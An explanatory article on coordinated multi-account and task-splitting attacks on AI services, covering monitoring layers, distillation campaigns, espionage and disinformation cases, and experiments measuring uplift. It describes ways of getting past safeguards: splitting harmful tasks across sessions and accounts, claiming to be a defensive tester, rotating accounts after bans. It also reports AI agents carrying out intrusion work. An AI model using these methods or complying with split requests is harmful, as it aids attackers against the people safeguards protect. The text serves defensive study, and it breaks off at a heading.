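# Coordinated multi-account attacks on AI systems, and why tests by single red-teamers miss them

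## What is a coordinated multi-account attack?

In a coordinated multi-account attack, one person or a group uses several accounts on an AI service to pursue a single harmful goal. The service would probably refuse a request that stated the whole goal, so the attacker divides the work among accounts, each of which sends only requests that could have come from an ordinary user. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), most language model services judge only the current request, which leaves them open to this kind of attack.

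Tests of these services tend to have the same gap. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Most red-team tests of AI systems are single-tester evaluations, in which many people may take part but each works alone and the organisers judge each attempt separately.

### Sessions, accounts and people

The provider is the company that runs the model. A session is one conversation with the model, or one run of an agent (a model that carries out a task with software tools). Each session has its own context, which is the text the model can draw on for its next reply. A new session starts without any memory of earlier ones unless the user has turned on a memory feature. An account is the identity under which the provider records use, sends bills and imposes bans.

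An account does not always correspond to one person. One person may hold a dozen accounts, and a business that builds its product on another company's model may send all its customers' requests through a single account. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, a help page for businesses that build on its Claude models, suggests that they give each end user an ID, but sharing those IDs with Anthropic is optional. If a business doesn't share them, its users' requests all appear to Anthropic to come from one customer.

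### What each layer of protection can see

A request to a large AI service typically meets two automatic checks before the user has a complete answer, and two slower ones afterwards.

The first defense is the model's own refusal. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests, such as those for malicious code, and it can use everything in the current session so far to decide. It can draw on the same user's other sessions only through a memory feature, and it cannot access other users' sessions.

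The provider runs classifiers, programs that label text as harmful or harmless, on what the user sends and what the model writes. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several running at once, each for one kind of harm. When one flags something, the company can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. These checks have to be quick. Sun and colleagues point out that a check on the request can finish before the first word of the answer appears, whereas a check on the answer must either delay the text or let the user see the opening before any block takes effect. The checks also have to use little computing power per token, since Anthropic runs its classifiers over trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Both requirements probably favour checks that consider only a limited amount of text. Brown, Sabbaghi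 and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that standard monitors treat each conversation in isolation. A refusal or classifier that considers only one conversation at a time is a per-conversation safeguard.

Action against the account is slower. Anthropic's staff look at patterns of violations and may warn the user or close the account. This layer relies on one account's record over weeks or months. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts, receiving 36,000 appeals and overturning 1,500 bans. These figures don't show how many of the banned accounts belonged to people the company had already banned.

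The last layer is log review, which covers the most activity but acts latest. Anthropic writes that it monitors traffic "beyond single prompts and individual accounts". Its software groups conversations into broad topics, or summarizes them and searches the summaries for harms visible only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation. Investigators compare unusual spikes in activity with normal use and with reports from outside the company. This is generally called population-level abuse monitoring. In September 2026, writing about the release of its Astra model, OpenAI listed much the same layers: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection followed by threat disruption.

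Reviewers read logs after the attacker already has the answers, and they can do so only if the logs have been kept. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, Anthropic required 30 days' retention of traffic on its strongest models to defend against misuse, and some business customers objected. Anthropic responded with a scheme, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that keeps the data in cloud storage under the customer's control. The Stack reports that monitoring remains compulsory. Even the widest layer may therefore depend on records that the provider does not hold itself.

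### Turns, sessions, accounts

An attacker can spread a task over the turns of one conversation, several sessions of one account, or several accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its own refusals. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks that unfold over many turns, sorts monitors by whether they can read one turn, one whole session, or several sessions together.

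Within one conversation, the attacker might begin with innocent background and move towards the harmful request in small steps. In controlled tests, Li and colleagues found evidence that such attacks succeed more because the attacker arranges the steps deliberately than because of the conversation's length or the number of queries. A monitor can miss the gradual shift if it checks only the latest message. Reading the full transcript gives it all the evidence, though it may still fail to recognise the attack.

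If the attacker opens a new session for each step, no single transcript contains the whole attack, but the account's history does. Detecting the attack requires a stateful monitor, which keeps evidence from earlier requests and uses it to judge the current one. Brown and colleagues built and tested such a monitor, explicitly assuming that the provider can trace all of an attacker's queries to one stable account.

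Spread over accounts, the evidence is not in any single history. The provider needs a cross-account monitor, which combines evidence from different accounts, and to know which accounts to combine it needs linkage, some sign that they belong to the same actor. Li and colleagues put all joint analysis of sessions under one heading, "cross-session". For a defender the two cases are far apart, because in one the provider already has the link in its own records and in the other it has to infer it. (The survey's experiments cover attacks within single conversations only; what it concludes about split sessions is analysis.)

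### Pieces A, B and C

In what researchers call a decomposition attack, an attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable, then combines the answers outside the service. Suppose that a harmful task needs three pieces of information, A, B and C. Each is harmless alone and commonly requested, with students asking for A, technicians for B and hobbyists for C. The attacker asks for A from one account, B from a second and C from a third, then puts the answers together on their own computer.

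The first account's transcript contains a question about A and a good answer to it. Given that transcript, answering was the right decision. The harmful goal exists only in what the attacker later does with three answers, so even a better classifier could not find it in the transcript. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two imagined worlds in which the provider's records are identical. In one, three strangers wanted A, B and C for their own purposes, and in the other, a single attacker wanted all three. A rule that uses only those records will treat the strangers and the attacker the same way.

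The provider could stop the attack by refusing everyone who asks for A, since the task needs all three pieces, but this would also turn away every student who asks. A student's request is a matched benign request, meaning that an ordinary user is asking for the same help that an attacker needs as one piece of a harmful task. Recall is the share of attacks that a monitor catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless use that it wrongly flags. If the provider can't tell the attacker from the students, the two rates rise and fall together. Blocking every request for A gives a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 100% among the students, and blocking half of those requests at random gives 50% for both.

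On a service with ten million harmless requests a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% means ten thousand wrong flags daily. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) studied the trade-off between detection and false positives for monitors that look for suspiciously similar queries. They derived upper bounds on the detection rate for a broad class of these monitors, so at least for that class, the trade-off is not due only to careless tuning.

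Plenty of harmful tasks do not fit the A, B, C pattern. Sun and colleagues admit a task to their study only if the service refuses it when asked directly, no single piece is enough, and the attacker's own weaker model cannot do the job unaided. The last condition matters because an attacker who can manage alone gains nothing from the detour. The usual word for the gain is uplift: how much more of a harmful task an attacker completes with the strong model than without it. Brown and colleagues write it as

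$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $T$ is a set of harmful tasks, $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share that the attacker completes by exploiting the strong model, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model completes by itself. An attacker who gets 20 tasks in 100 right alone and 60 with help has an uplift of 40 percentage points. In their own tests splitting gave attackers considerable uplift.

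### Four reasons to use many accounts

One reason to attack from several accounts is to split a task among them. The evidence is in the content of the requests, which would fit together if someone compared them across accounts.

Other attackers collect a model's outputs in bulk, for instance to build a copy of it, which is known as model extraction. Any one answer may be unremarkable, but the harm comes from having many of them. Extra accounts help because providers limit how fast each user may send requests, and because a single account with an enormous volume stands out. Defenders look for volume and regularity, which makes this a different detection problem from A, B and C.

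A third use of multiple accounts is to survive bans. The attacker may want a single forbidden answer that would fit in one conversation, but lose many accounts while finding a way to get it. The attacker learns from each block what does not get through. Sun and colleagues therefore count the whole campaign, which includes every request that serves one attacker's goal, across all accounts and including retries. This choice of unit changes the result a good deal. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 60 attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

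Some systems learn from their users, for example from ratings of answers, and a group of accounts can push such a system towards behaviour the attacker wants. One dishonest rating would have little effect among the honest ones, but a thousand that agree might change the system's behaviour if it treats them as independent opinions. The damage falls on everyone else who uses the system, whereas an attacker who splits a task across accounts obtains a harmful product and leaves the system unchanged.

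### Two older problems

Computer networks have long been vulnerable to one actor posing as many, and Douceur named and analysed this weakness for peer-to-peer systems in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Such systems keep copies of a file on several strangers' machines so that no single bad machine can destroy it, which works only if the strangers really are different. Douceur distinguished an entity, which is an actual participant, from the identity it presents to others, and defined a Sybil attack as the forging of multiple identities. He then asked whether participants could protect themselves by making each newcomer do work, such as solving a hard puzzle. He found that a participant with ten times the computing resources of the weakest member can still pass for ten, and that it can pass for any number if the checks happen at different times, because it can reuse the same resources. He concluded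 that only a trusted authority that vouches for identities can prevent the attack, except under conditions too strict for any large system to meet. An AI provider could serve as such an authority because it issues every account, but it can vouch only for what it has checked. Douceur warned that systems often rely on a stand-in for identity, such as the network address, and that an unrelated change elsewhere can make the stand-in worthless without anyone noticing.

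Stateful detection began with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture; researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Attackers who cannot inspect the classifier may find such a change by sending thousands of near-copies and watching the labels. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting this search instead of judging each picture separately. Their monitor stores each account's past queries in compressed form and measures the average distance between each new query and the 50 most similar earlier ones. If that average falls below a threshold, the provider closes the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

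Chen and colleagues measured success by the number of accounts an attacker would have to open. One standard attack needed about 14,700 queries on average to produce a single adversarial example and set off the alarm 288 times. Each alarm closed an account, so the attacker lost one every 51 queries, which is about as early as the monitor can react because it needs 50 earlier queries. The most effective attack they designed against their own defence succeeded 76% of the time and still required 97 accounts. The monitor therefore made the attack more expensive but not impossible, and the added expense depends on the price of a new account. They assumed that opening one involves some practical barrier, such as needing a valid credit card or phone number.

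Their method also relied on the near-copies resembling one another, but A, B and C don't have to be similar. Brown and colleagues adapted the per-account history to language models. Their monitor kept each user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30, and looked for a pattern of misuse among them.

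## What coordinated use of AI systems has been caught?

AI companies have described groups that run thousands of accounts at once, mostly to collect a model's answers in bulk. They have also described attackers who split harmful work into harmless-looking pieces over many sessions, but they seldom say how many accounts those sessions came from. They have rarely described both in one case. None of the cases below is a clear example of the A, B and C pattern, in which attackers deliberately give each piece to a different account, though one Iranian case comes close.

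### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of covertly distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts each company used, except that Moonshot used hundreds. The average is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks.

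The accounts stood out because they behaved alike. Anthropic saw synchronised traffic from DeepSeek's accounts, with identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. It interpreted this as load balancing, which spreads requests so that no single channel carries too many. Moonshot used several types of account, which made it harder to recognise them as a single operation. The prompts themselves could be ordinary, such as Anthropic's example of a request that Claude act as an expert data analyst and reason carefully from the data. One such request would be unremarkable, but variations on it came tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

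To identify who ran the linked accounts, Anthropic relied on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure details and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Anthropic says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so the switch is weaker evidence than the metadata, which Anthropic hasn't published.

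The labs probably opened few of these accounts themselves. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and labs there generally get it from proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. An investigator who links all of those accounts to the reseller still has to work out which customer sent each request.

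Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, names seven Chinese labs. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, over 3.4 million to Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.ai) in 17 days, and over 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days. The five counts add up to about 190 million, compared with 16 million in February. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second, where some accounts were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

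For four of the labs Anthropic gives a number of accounts alongside a number of exchanges, so one can work out how busy the average account was. (For Zhipu this assumes that the two figures refer to the same ten days.)

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | busiest day | nearly 3,000,000 | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
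| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

At its peak, the average Alibaba account sent a request every 100 seconds around the clock. The average Moonshot account sent about six a day, fewer than many ordinary users. A cap on requests per account could have stopped Alibaba's accounts but would have missed most of Moonshot's, though it could have caught a few if they were much busier than average.

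Moonshot's requests were also hard to recognise by their content, because real people had written them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly passing its own customers' questions to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model, and keeping at least some of the exchanges for training. A classifier that read one of these exchanges would usually have found an ordinary question with an ordinary purpose. In such cases, evidence of coordination has to come from outside the text, such as from the network of accounts that carried it.

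The other two labs got their data in different ways. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax, apparently to harvest customers' questions and Claude's answers. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. A lab that buys transcripts doesn't need any accounts, so a provider could not find it by linking accounts. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software, which may be how Anthropic learned of the purchases.

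Most recently, on 12 October, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), citing early evidence, that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. It now estimated that the proxy networks had hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, and said that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round its defences.

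The reduction is hard to interpret. Anthropic can only measure what it recognises as distillation, so a campaign it never noticed would presumably be missing from the figures both before and after the reduction. CNN Chile also reports that the reduction applies to Anthropic's own platform, while the attackers spread their traffic across that platform, outside cloud services and other AI companies. Some of the missing traffic may have moved elsewhere.

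### Is distillation an attack?

Anthropic objects to covert, industrial-scale distillation without permission, and to the false identities, stolen cards and stolen login credentials that make it possible. It does not object to distillation itself, which AI companies routinely use to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. It also says that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that copying lets Chinese labs get round American controls on the export of advanced chips.

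The complaint about fraud is the easiest to accept, since paying with a stolen card is wrong whatever one buys. The complaint about copying is more debatable. Without the fraud, a customer is training a model on answers it paid for, in breach of the seller's terms. AI developers train their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, so a general rule against learning from someone's output without permission would apply to them too. Anthropic's argument about safeguards is stronger because it doesn't depend on who owns the answers. The company reports that in its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the harvested exchanges contained little on those subjects, though its September report gives no figures for this.

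Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment in October, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic competes with all seven labs and has consistently supported the export controls that it says they undermine, so it has an interest in people believing the accusation. That is a reason to check the underlying records, but not to think the accusation is false. Even readers who see no harm in copying a model can learn from these cases how one actor runs thousands of accounts.

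### Harmful tasks split over sessions

The best-known case of a split task is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic named the group behind it GTG-1002, where GTG stands for "generative threat group". According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

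The human operators chose a target. The group's software then used Claude to divide the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing whether a password worked, and to hand them to other Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The software tracked the attack's progress, combined the results from many sessions and adapted the next requests to what the agents had found. This is a decomposition attack in which a program combines the results, which the attacker in the earlier example did by hand. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people approving the main decisions. Claude also made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

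It is difficult to say how much splitting the work contributed, because the operators also claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. Splitting the work might have been less effective without the cover story, which might have worked nearly as well on its own.

The role of accounts is even less clear. Anthropic writes that it banned accounts over ten days as it identified them, so there was more than one, but it doesn't say how many there were or whether different parts of one intrusion went through different accounts. It says the "sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection, so it apparently didn't catch the group by fitting the pieces together. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, at several per second, and a slower group might have avoided detection for longer. MITRE, an American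 non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, includes the case and largely follows Anthropic's description, but it attributes the operation to an actor with a "likely China nexus", whereas Anthropic describes a Chinese state-sponsored group.

On 4 August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, published findings from prompt logs it had recovered from criminals' own computers, which ran coding assistants from several companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, criminals divided projects across sessions and files so that no single request appeared harmful. Equally often, they claimed to own the system they were attacking. Talos found no sophisticated evasion and concluded that the safeguards "did not provide much protection", whichever company had made the model. When a model refused,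 some criminals switched to another.

The clearest example of splitting work in this research was Hephaestus, a toolkit that Oasis Security analysed. Its operators set up more than a dozen agents with different roles, and no agent had the whole objective. As with GTG-1002, this shows that the work was spread over many agents and sessions, but not that it was spread over many accounts, because one account can run all of them.

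Unlike the providers' own evidence, Talos's logs include requests that got past the safeguards without the AI company noticing, and they cover several companies' products. But the sample includes only people whose computers Talos could get logs from, and careful attackers are probably rare among them.

Two cases in Anthropic's September collection involve the same method. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles and, according to Anthropic, divided the work among sessions so that none revealed the full intent. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation and banned its accounts, but did not say how many there were.

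The other case, GTG-30006, is the one that comes close to A, B and C. An Iranian actor built spying software and fake login pages to use against people inside Iran, working through free Claude accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single user. The actor broke the projects into individually harmless web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards worked less well when the actor split the work across later, smaller sessions.

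So this actor had many accounts and also split harmful tasks into pieces. Anthropic doesn't say whether the pieces of one project went to different accounts. They may have, or the actor may have worked on one account until it hit a usage limit or a ban and then opened the next. A provider would need a cross-account monitor only if the pieces were spread across accounts. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it discovered the accounts.

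### Counting accounts and counting people

In other cases the accounts belong to an organisation, and their number may simply reflect the number of staff. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that it linked to a pro-Russian influence operation. The users had hidden their location to get round OpenAI's block on Russia, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, Fortune). The users wrote social media posts, some in the names of invented people, that promoted the International Burke Institute. The institute describes itself as an expert community based in Israel, but OpenAI calls it the core of the operation. OpenAI reviewed 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were real academic work credited to the wrong authors.

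The institute rejects the charge and says that other people citing its work or using its name is not evidence of cooperation or a common purpose. Fortune's reporting supports part of OpenAI's case. Quiroz-Gutierrez reached one professor listed as an expert on the website, who said she had no connection with the institute. That suggests the institute was misusing people's names, but it doesn't show whether the ChatGPT accounts belonged together, which outsiders can't see. The users also had little need to split up their requests, since a service would be unlikely to refuse to write one post praising a think tank.

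Anthropic describes similar groups. Two Iranian security units ran 16 Claude accounts between them and built tools for the same surveillance database. Four accounts belonged to people producing material for Russian state media. In an operation Anthropic ties to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, the users shared no account infrastructure and did not visibly coordinate, but a shared AI agent and the same working instructions in every workspace connected them. Anthropic thinks someone was probably directing them centrally but could not confirm it.

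The clearest case of a single actor using many accounts is a person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 of them to avoid limits and detection while producing fake political news in Bengali. A program asked Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 image descriptions, for a total of at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. That is about 100 batches, or three to four per account. Each batch was finished disinformation rather than an innocent-looking part of it, and the program's file name began with "fake_news", so a safeguard that checks one conversation at a time had a fair chance to detect each one.

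The account numbers in these reports can refer to social media accounts rather than accounts on the AI service, and a single AI account can be enough to run a large network of fake people. A French advertising agency used one Claude account to run about 70 fake news sites, an X account for each site, and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments.

One account can also serve many people. Anthropic found a Claude account that a reseller used to relay requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used it to draft a grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. A stateful monitor that treated the account as one person would have combined all of these customers' requests. In another case, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties using stolen API keys (the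 codes that give software access to a model), and the activity would have appeared in Anthropic's records under the names of the keys' owners.

Anthropic traced nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers developing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work, so someone who started from one of those eight would have found nothing wrong.

### How the cases came to light

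Anthropic's investigators get leads from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, outside partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. Several of these sources appear in the September cases. A tip from a group that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries exposed a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI passed on information about a repeat offender in Kenya. The French agency's websites drew attention when they published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another.

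In one biology case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators followed it up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. A safeguard that checks one conversation at a time can thus lead to a whole network if a person looks into what it flags. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and working under new identities within weeks. The number of accounts a company bans can therefore be much larger than the number of people it has stopped.

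For many of the other cases, Anthropic says only that it found the activity through "internal investigations" or "internal detections". Those phrases could mean that software comparing accounts flagged the activity, or that an analyst noticed something odd in one transcript. The published descriptions rarely make clear which happened, so they offer little evidence about whether cross-account monitoring works.

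Whatever the detection method, it succeeded in all of these cases. In a separate study of cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic examined 832 accounts, all of which it had already banned. The September cases are an even narrower selection, since the company chose them as the most notable and novel and says that they "aren't typical misuse". Nobody can calculate recall, the share of attacks that are detected, from these cases alone, because that requires the number of attacks that went undetected.

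The shortage of clear A, B and C cases could mean that such attacks are rare or that they go unnoticed, since an attacker who keeps accounts well separated is the least likely to end up in a threat report. Talos's logs offer a little evidence that they are rare, at least among ordinary criminals. The criminals in those logs were getting what they wanted with several sessions and a false claim of ownership. As long as that works, they have little reason to pay for a network of accounts.

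A provider also sees only its own part of a campaign, as Anthropic acknowledged about GTG-1002. In a later fraud case, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, while models from other companies produced the pictures and suggested replies for hired workers. Anthropic notes that the deception was not visible in any single exchange. If the studio had divided the work more evenly among the companies, each might have seen even less of it.

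Outsiders have checked some of the claims in these reports. The journalists' network Forbidden Stories described one surveillance vendor in 2023, three years before Anthropic banned an account that appeared to belong to it. Microsoft had independently documented an attack on hotel networks that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. But these checks only cover what happened outside the AI service. Only the provider has the logs that show how many accounts there were and why it believes they are linked, and no outsider has verified the count.

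The provider also has a reputation to protect. Anthropic was planning a stock-market listing when it published the September cases, the radio station WDBO reported. That gave it a reason to emphasize what it had stopped. Its admissions of failure are easier to believe. In one Chinese surveillance case, for example, Anthropic concedes that Claude "complied across many sessions without intervention".

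## Does splitting a harmful task help the attacker and hide the purpose?

Attackers in the known cases often combined splitting with a cover story, but researchers can isolate the effect of splitting by giving a model the same task whole and in pieces. In their experiments, splitting has consistently reduced refusals and has often let an attacker finish tasks that the attacker's own model couldn't do alone. The size of the gain is much less certain. It depends on how capable the attacker's model is and, in one of the main experiments, on how the researchers scored refusals.

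### Two early experiments

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) observed that an attacker doesn't need a forbidden answer if several permitted answers add up to it. Most tests of safeguards only checked whether a model could be made to produce a forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues called an attacker who wants such a text a security adversary, and one who only wants to learn more about a forbidden subject an inferential adversary.

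Their attack used two models. A small one played the attacker. It turned a forbidden question into several innocent ones, put them to a larger model behind a safety filter, noted the useful part of each reply, and finally answered the original question from its notes. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. This format allowed the researchers to record the probability that the small model gave to the right answer before and after the attack. They defined the leak, which they call impermissible information leakage (IIL), as

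$$\text{IIL} = p_{\text{after}} \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

The logarithm depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so on its own it would be the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, even though the attacker has still learned almost nothing in the first case. Multiplying it by the final probability gives a leak of about 0.02 in the first case and about 2 in the second, using natural logarithms.

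On the biology questions, splitting leaked 0.95 on this scale with Mistral 7B as the attacker and 0.59 with Llama 8B. PAIR, a jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a forbidden request until another model answers it, leaked 0.43 and 0.28. Splitting also set off the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack with Mistral compared with 1.15 for PAIR. On the chemistry questions, splitting's advantage was clear with Llama but could have been chance with Mistral.

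Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any defence that guarantees a limit on this kind of leak makes the model less useful to honest users. They designed one such defence, which randomly returns an empty reply and does so more often when a reply could leak more.

All the pieces in that attack went to the guarded model, so each had to be acceptable. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, 2024) dropped this requirement by giving the attacker a second, unguarded model for the openly malicious steps. Many harmful tasks have one part that is difficult but innocent and another that is malicious but easy. The attacker can send the first to a strong guarded model and the second to a weak unguarded one.

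In one test by Jones and colleagues, the attacker wanted a program with a deliberate security flaw. The attacker had the stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, write a secure program without mentioning the flaw, then had the weaker model, Llama 2 70B, add it. Over 300 such tasks, the two models together succeeded 43% of the time, compared with about 3% at best for Llama alone and 0% for Claude alone. Having each model do both steps by itself helped little or not at all, so the gain came from combining the models, not from splitting the task.

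That pair showed the largest jump of any combination they tried. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that security experts would have been better judges, but hiring them to label 12,000 outputs would have cost too much.

Brown and colleagues raise a more basic objection to both studies. If the strong model will answer the harmful question directly, the attacker has no reason to split it. They found that strong models did not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues gave for malicious scripts, and that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions. On WMDP, splitting actually lowered accuracy compared with asking directly. (Glukhov and colleagues had partly anticipated this by using only questions that their filter flagged.)

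### Questions that only a strong model can answer

Like Sun and colleagues, Brown and colleagues needed questions that the strong model refused when asked directly and that the weak model could not answer alone, so that they could measure uplift over the weak model. A strong model without safeguards also had to be able to answer them, because otherwise an attack might fail simply because the question was too hard.

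Few questions meet all of these conditions. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful and more difficult ones, which produced 4,800 candidates. Several strong models that were willing to answer agreed on the answer to 4,042 of them. Claude refused 1,227 of those, and after the researchers removed the ones that weak models could answer, 50 biology questions remained. (Their appendix describes three rounds of generation that add up to 7,500 candidates, so the yield was 1% or a little less.)

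The "correct" answer to each question is the one the strong models agreed on, so a mistake they all shared would be marked correct. Some evidence suggests that the questions do measure biology. Across ten models, scores on them correlated at 0.94 with ability on other biology tests, compared with 0.11 for the original WMDP questions.

The attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). It split each question, sent the pieces to the strong model and chose an answer from the replies. Every method could call the strong model 12 times per question. Brown and colleagues also tried an improved attack with more pieces and a Qwen model that had been trained on harmless exam questions to split questions better. The table shows the percentage of the 50 questions that each method got right. "Best jailbreak" is the highest score among four jailbreak methods.

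| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split | Split, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

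Splitting beat jailbreaks by a wide margin only on GPT-5, though the improved version also had a clear lead on o3. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, jailbreaks did as well or better. Brown and colleagues conclude that splitting works best against the models with the strictest safeguards, because a jailbreak still has to get an obviously harmful request past them. The GPT-5 result fits that conclusion well, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused nearly every harmful request made directly, and the best jailbreak and the improved splitting attack did about equally well on it.

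Each of the 50 questions is worth two points. Chance in which questions survived the filters gives a score near 50% a standard error of about seven points, so gaps of a few points in the table mean little, except in GPT-5's row.

### What guessing does to the scores

Each question has four options, so an attacker who guesses should score about 25%. Qwen scored 28 to 33% when it split the questions and answered all the pieces itself. GPT-5 scored only 1.3% because refusals counted as wrong answers. The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% therefore exaggerates what the attacker gained, since an attacker who was refused could have guessed. Measured against guessing or Qwen's own scores, the uplift is 12 to 26 points, depending on the version of the attack.

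One can also estimate how many answers the attacker really learned. If the attacker knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

A score of 50.6% then corresponds to knowing about 34% of the answers, which is still a serious leak from a model that refused nearly all of these questions when asked directly.

The scoring probably also makes the jailbreaks look worse than they were. In the splitting attack, Qwen always chooses an option at the end, no matter what the strong model refused, but a jailbreak that ends in a refusal seems to score nothing. If all the failures of the best jailbreak on GPT-5 were refusals and the attacker had guessed each time, its score would have been about 39% instead of 18.7%. Splitting would still have scored higher, but by 6 to 12 points instead of 27 to 32.

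The multiple-choice format also helps the attacker in a way that is harder to correct for. Qwen saw the four options when it split the question, so it could ask about each one. A person planning an attack has no list of options, and picking the right one falls far short of carrying out laboratory work.

### How much a better helper changes

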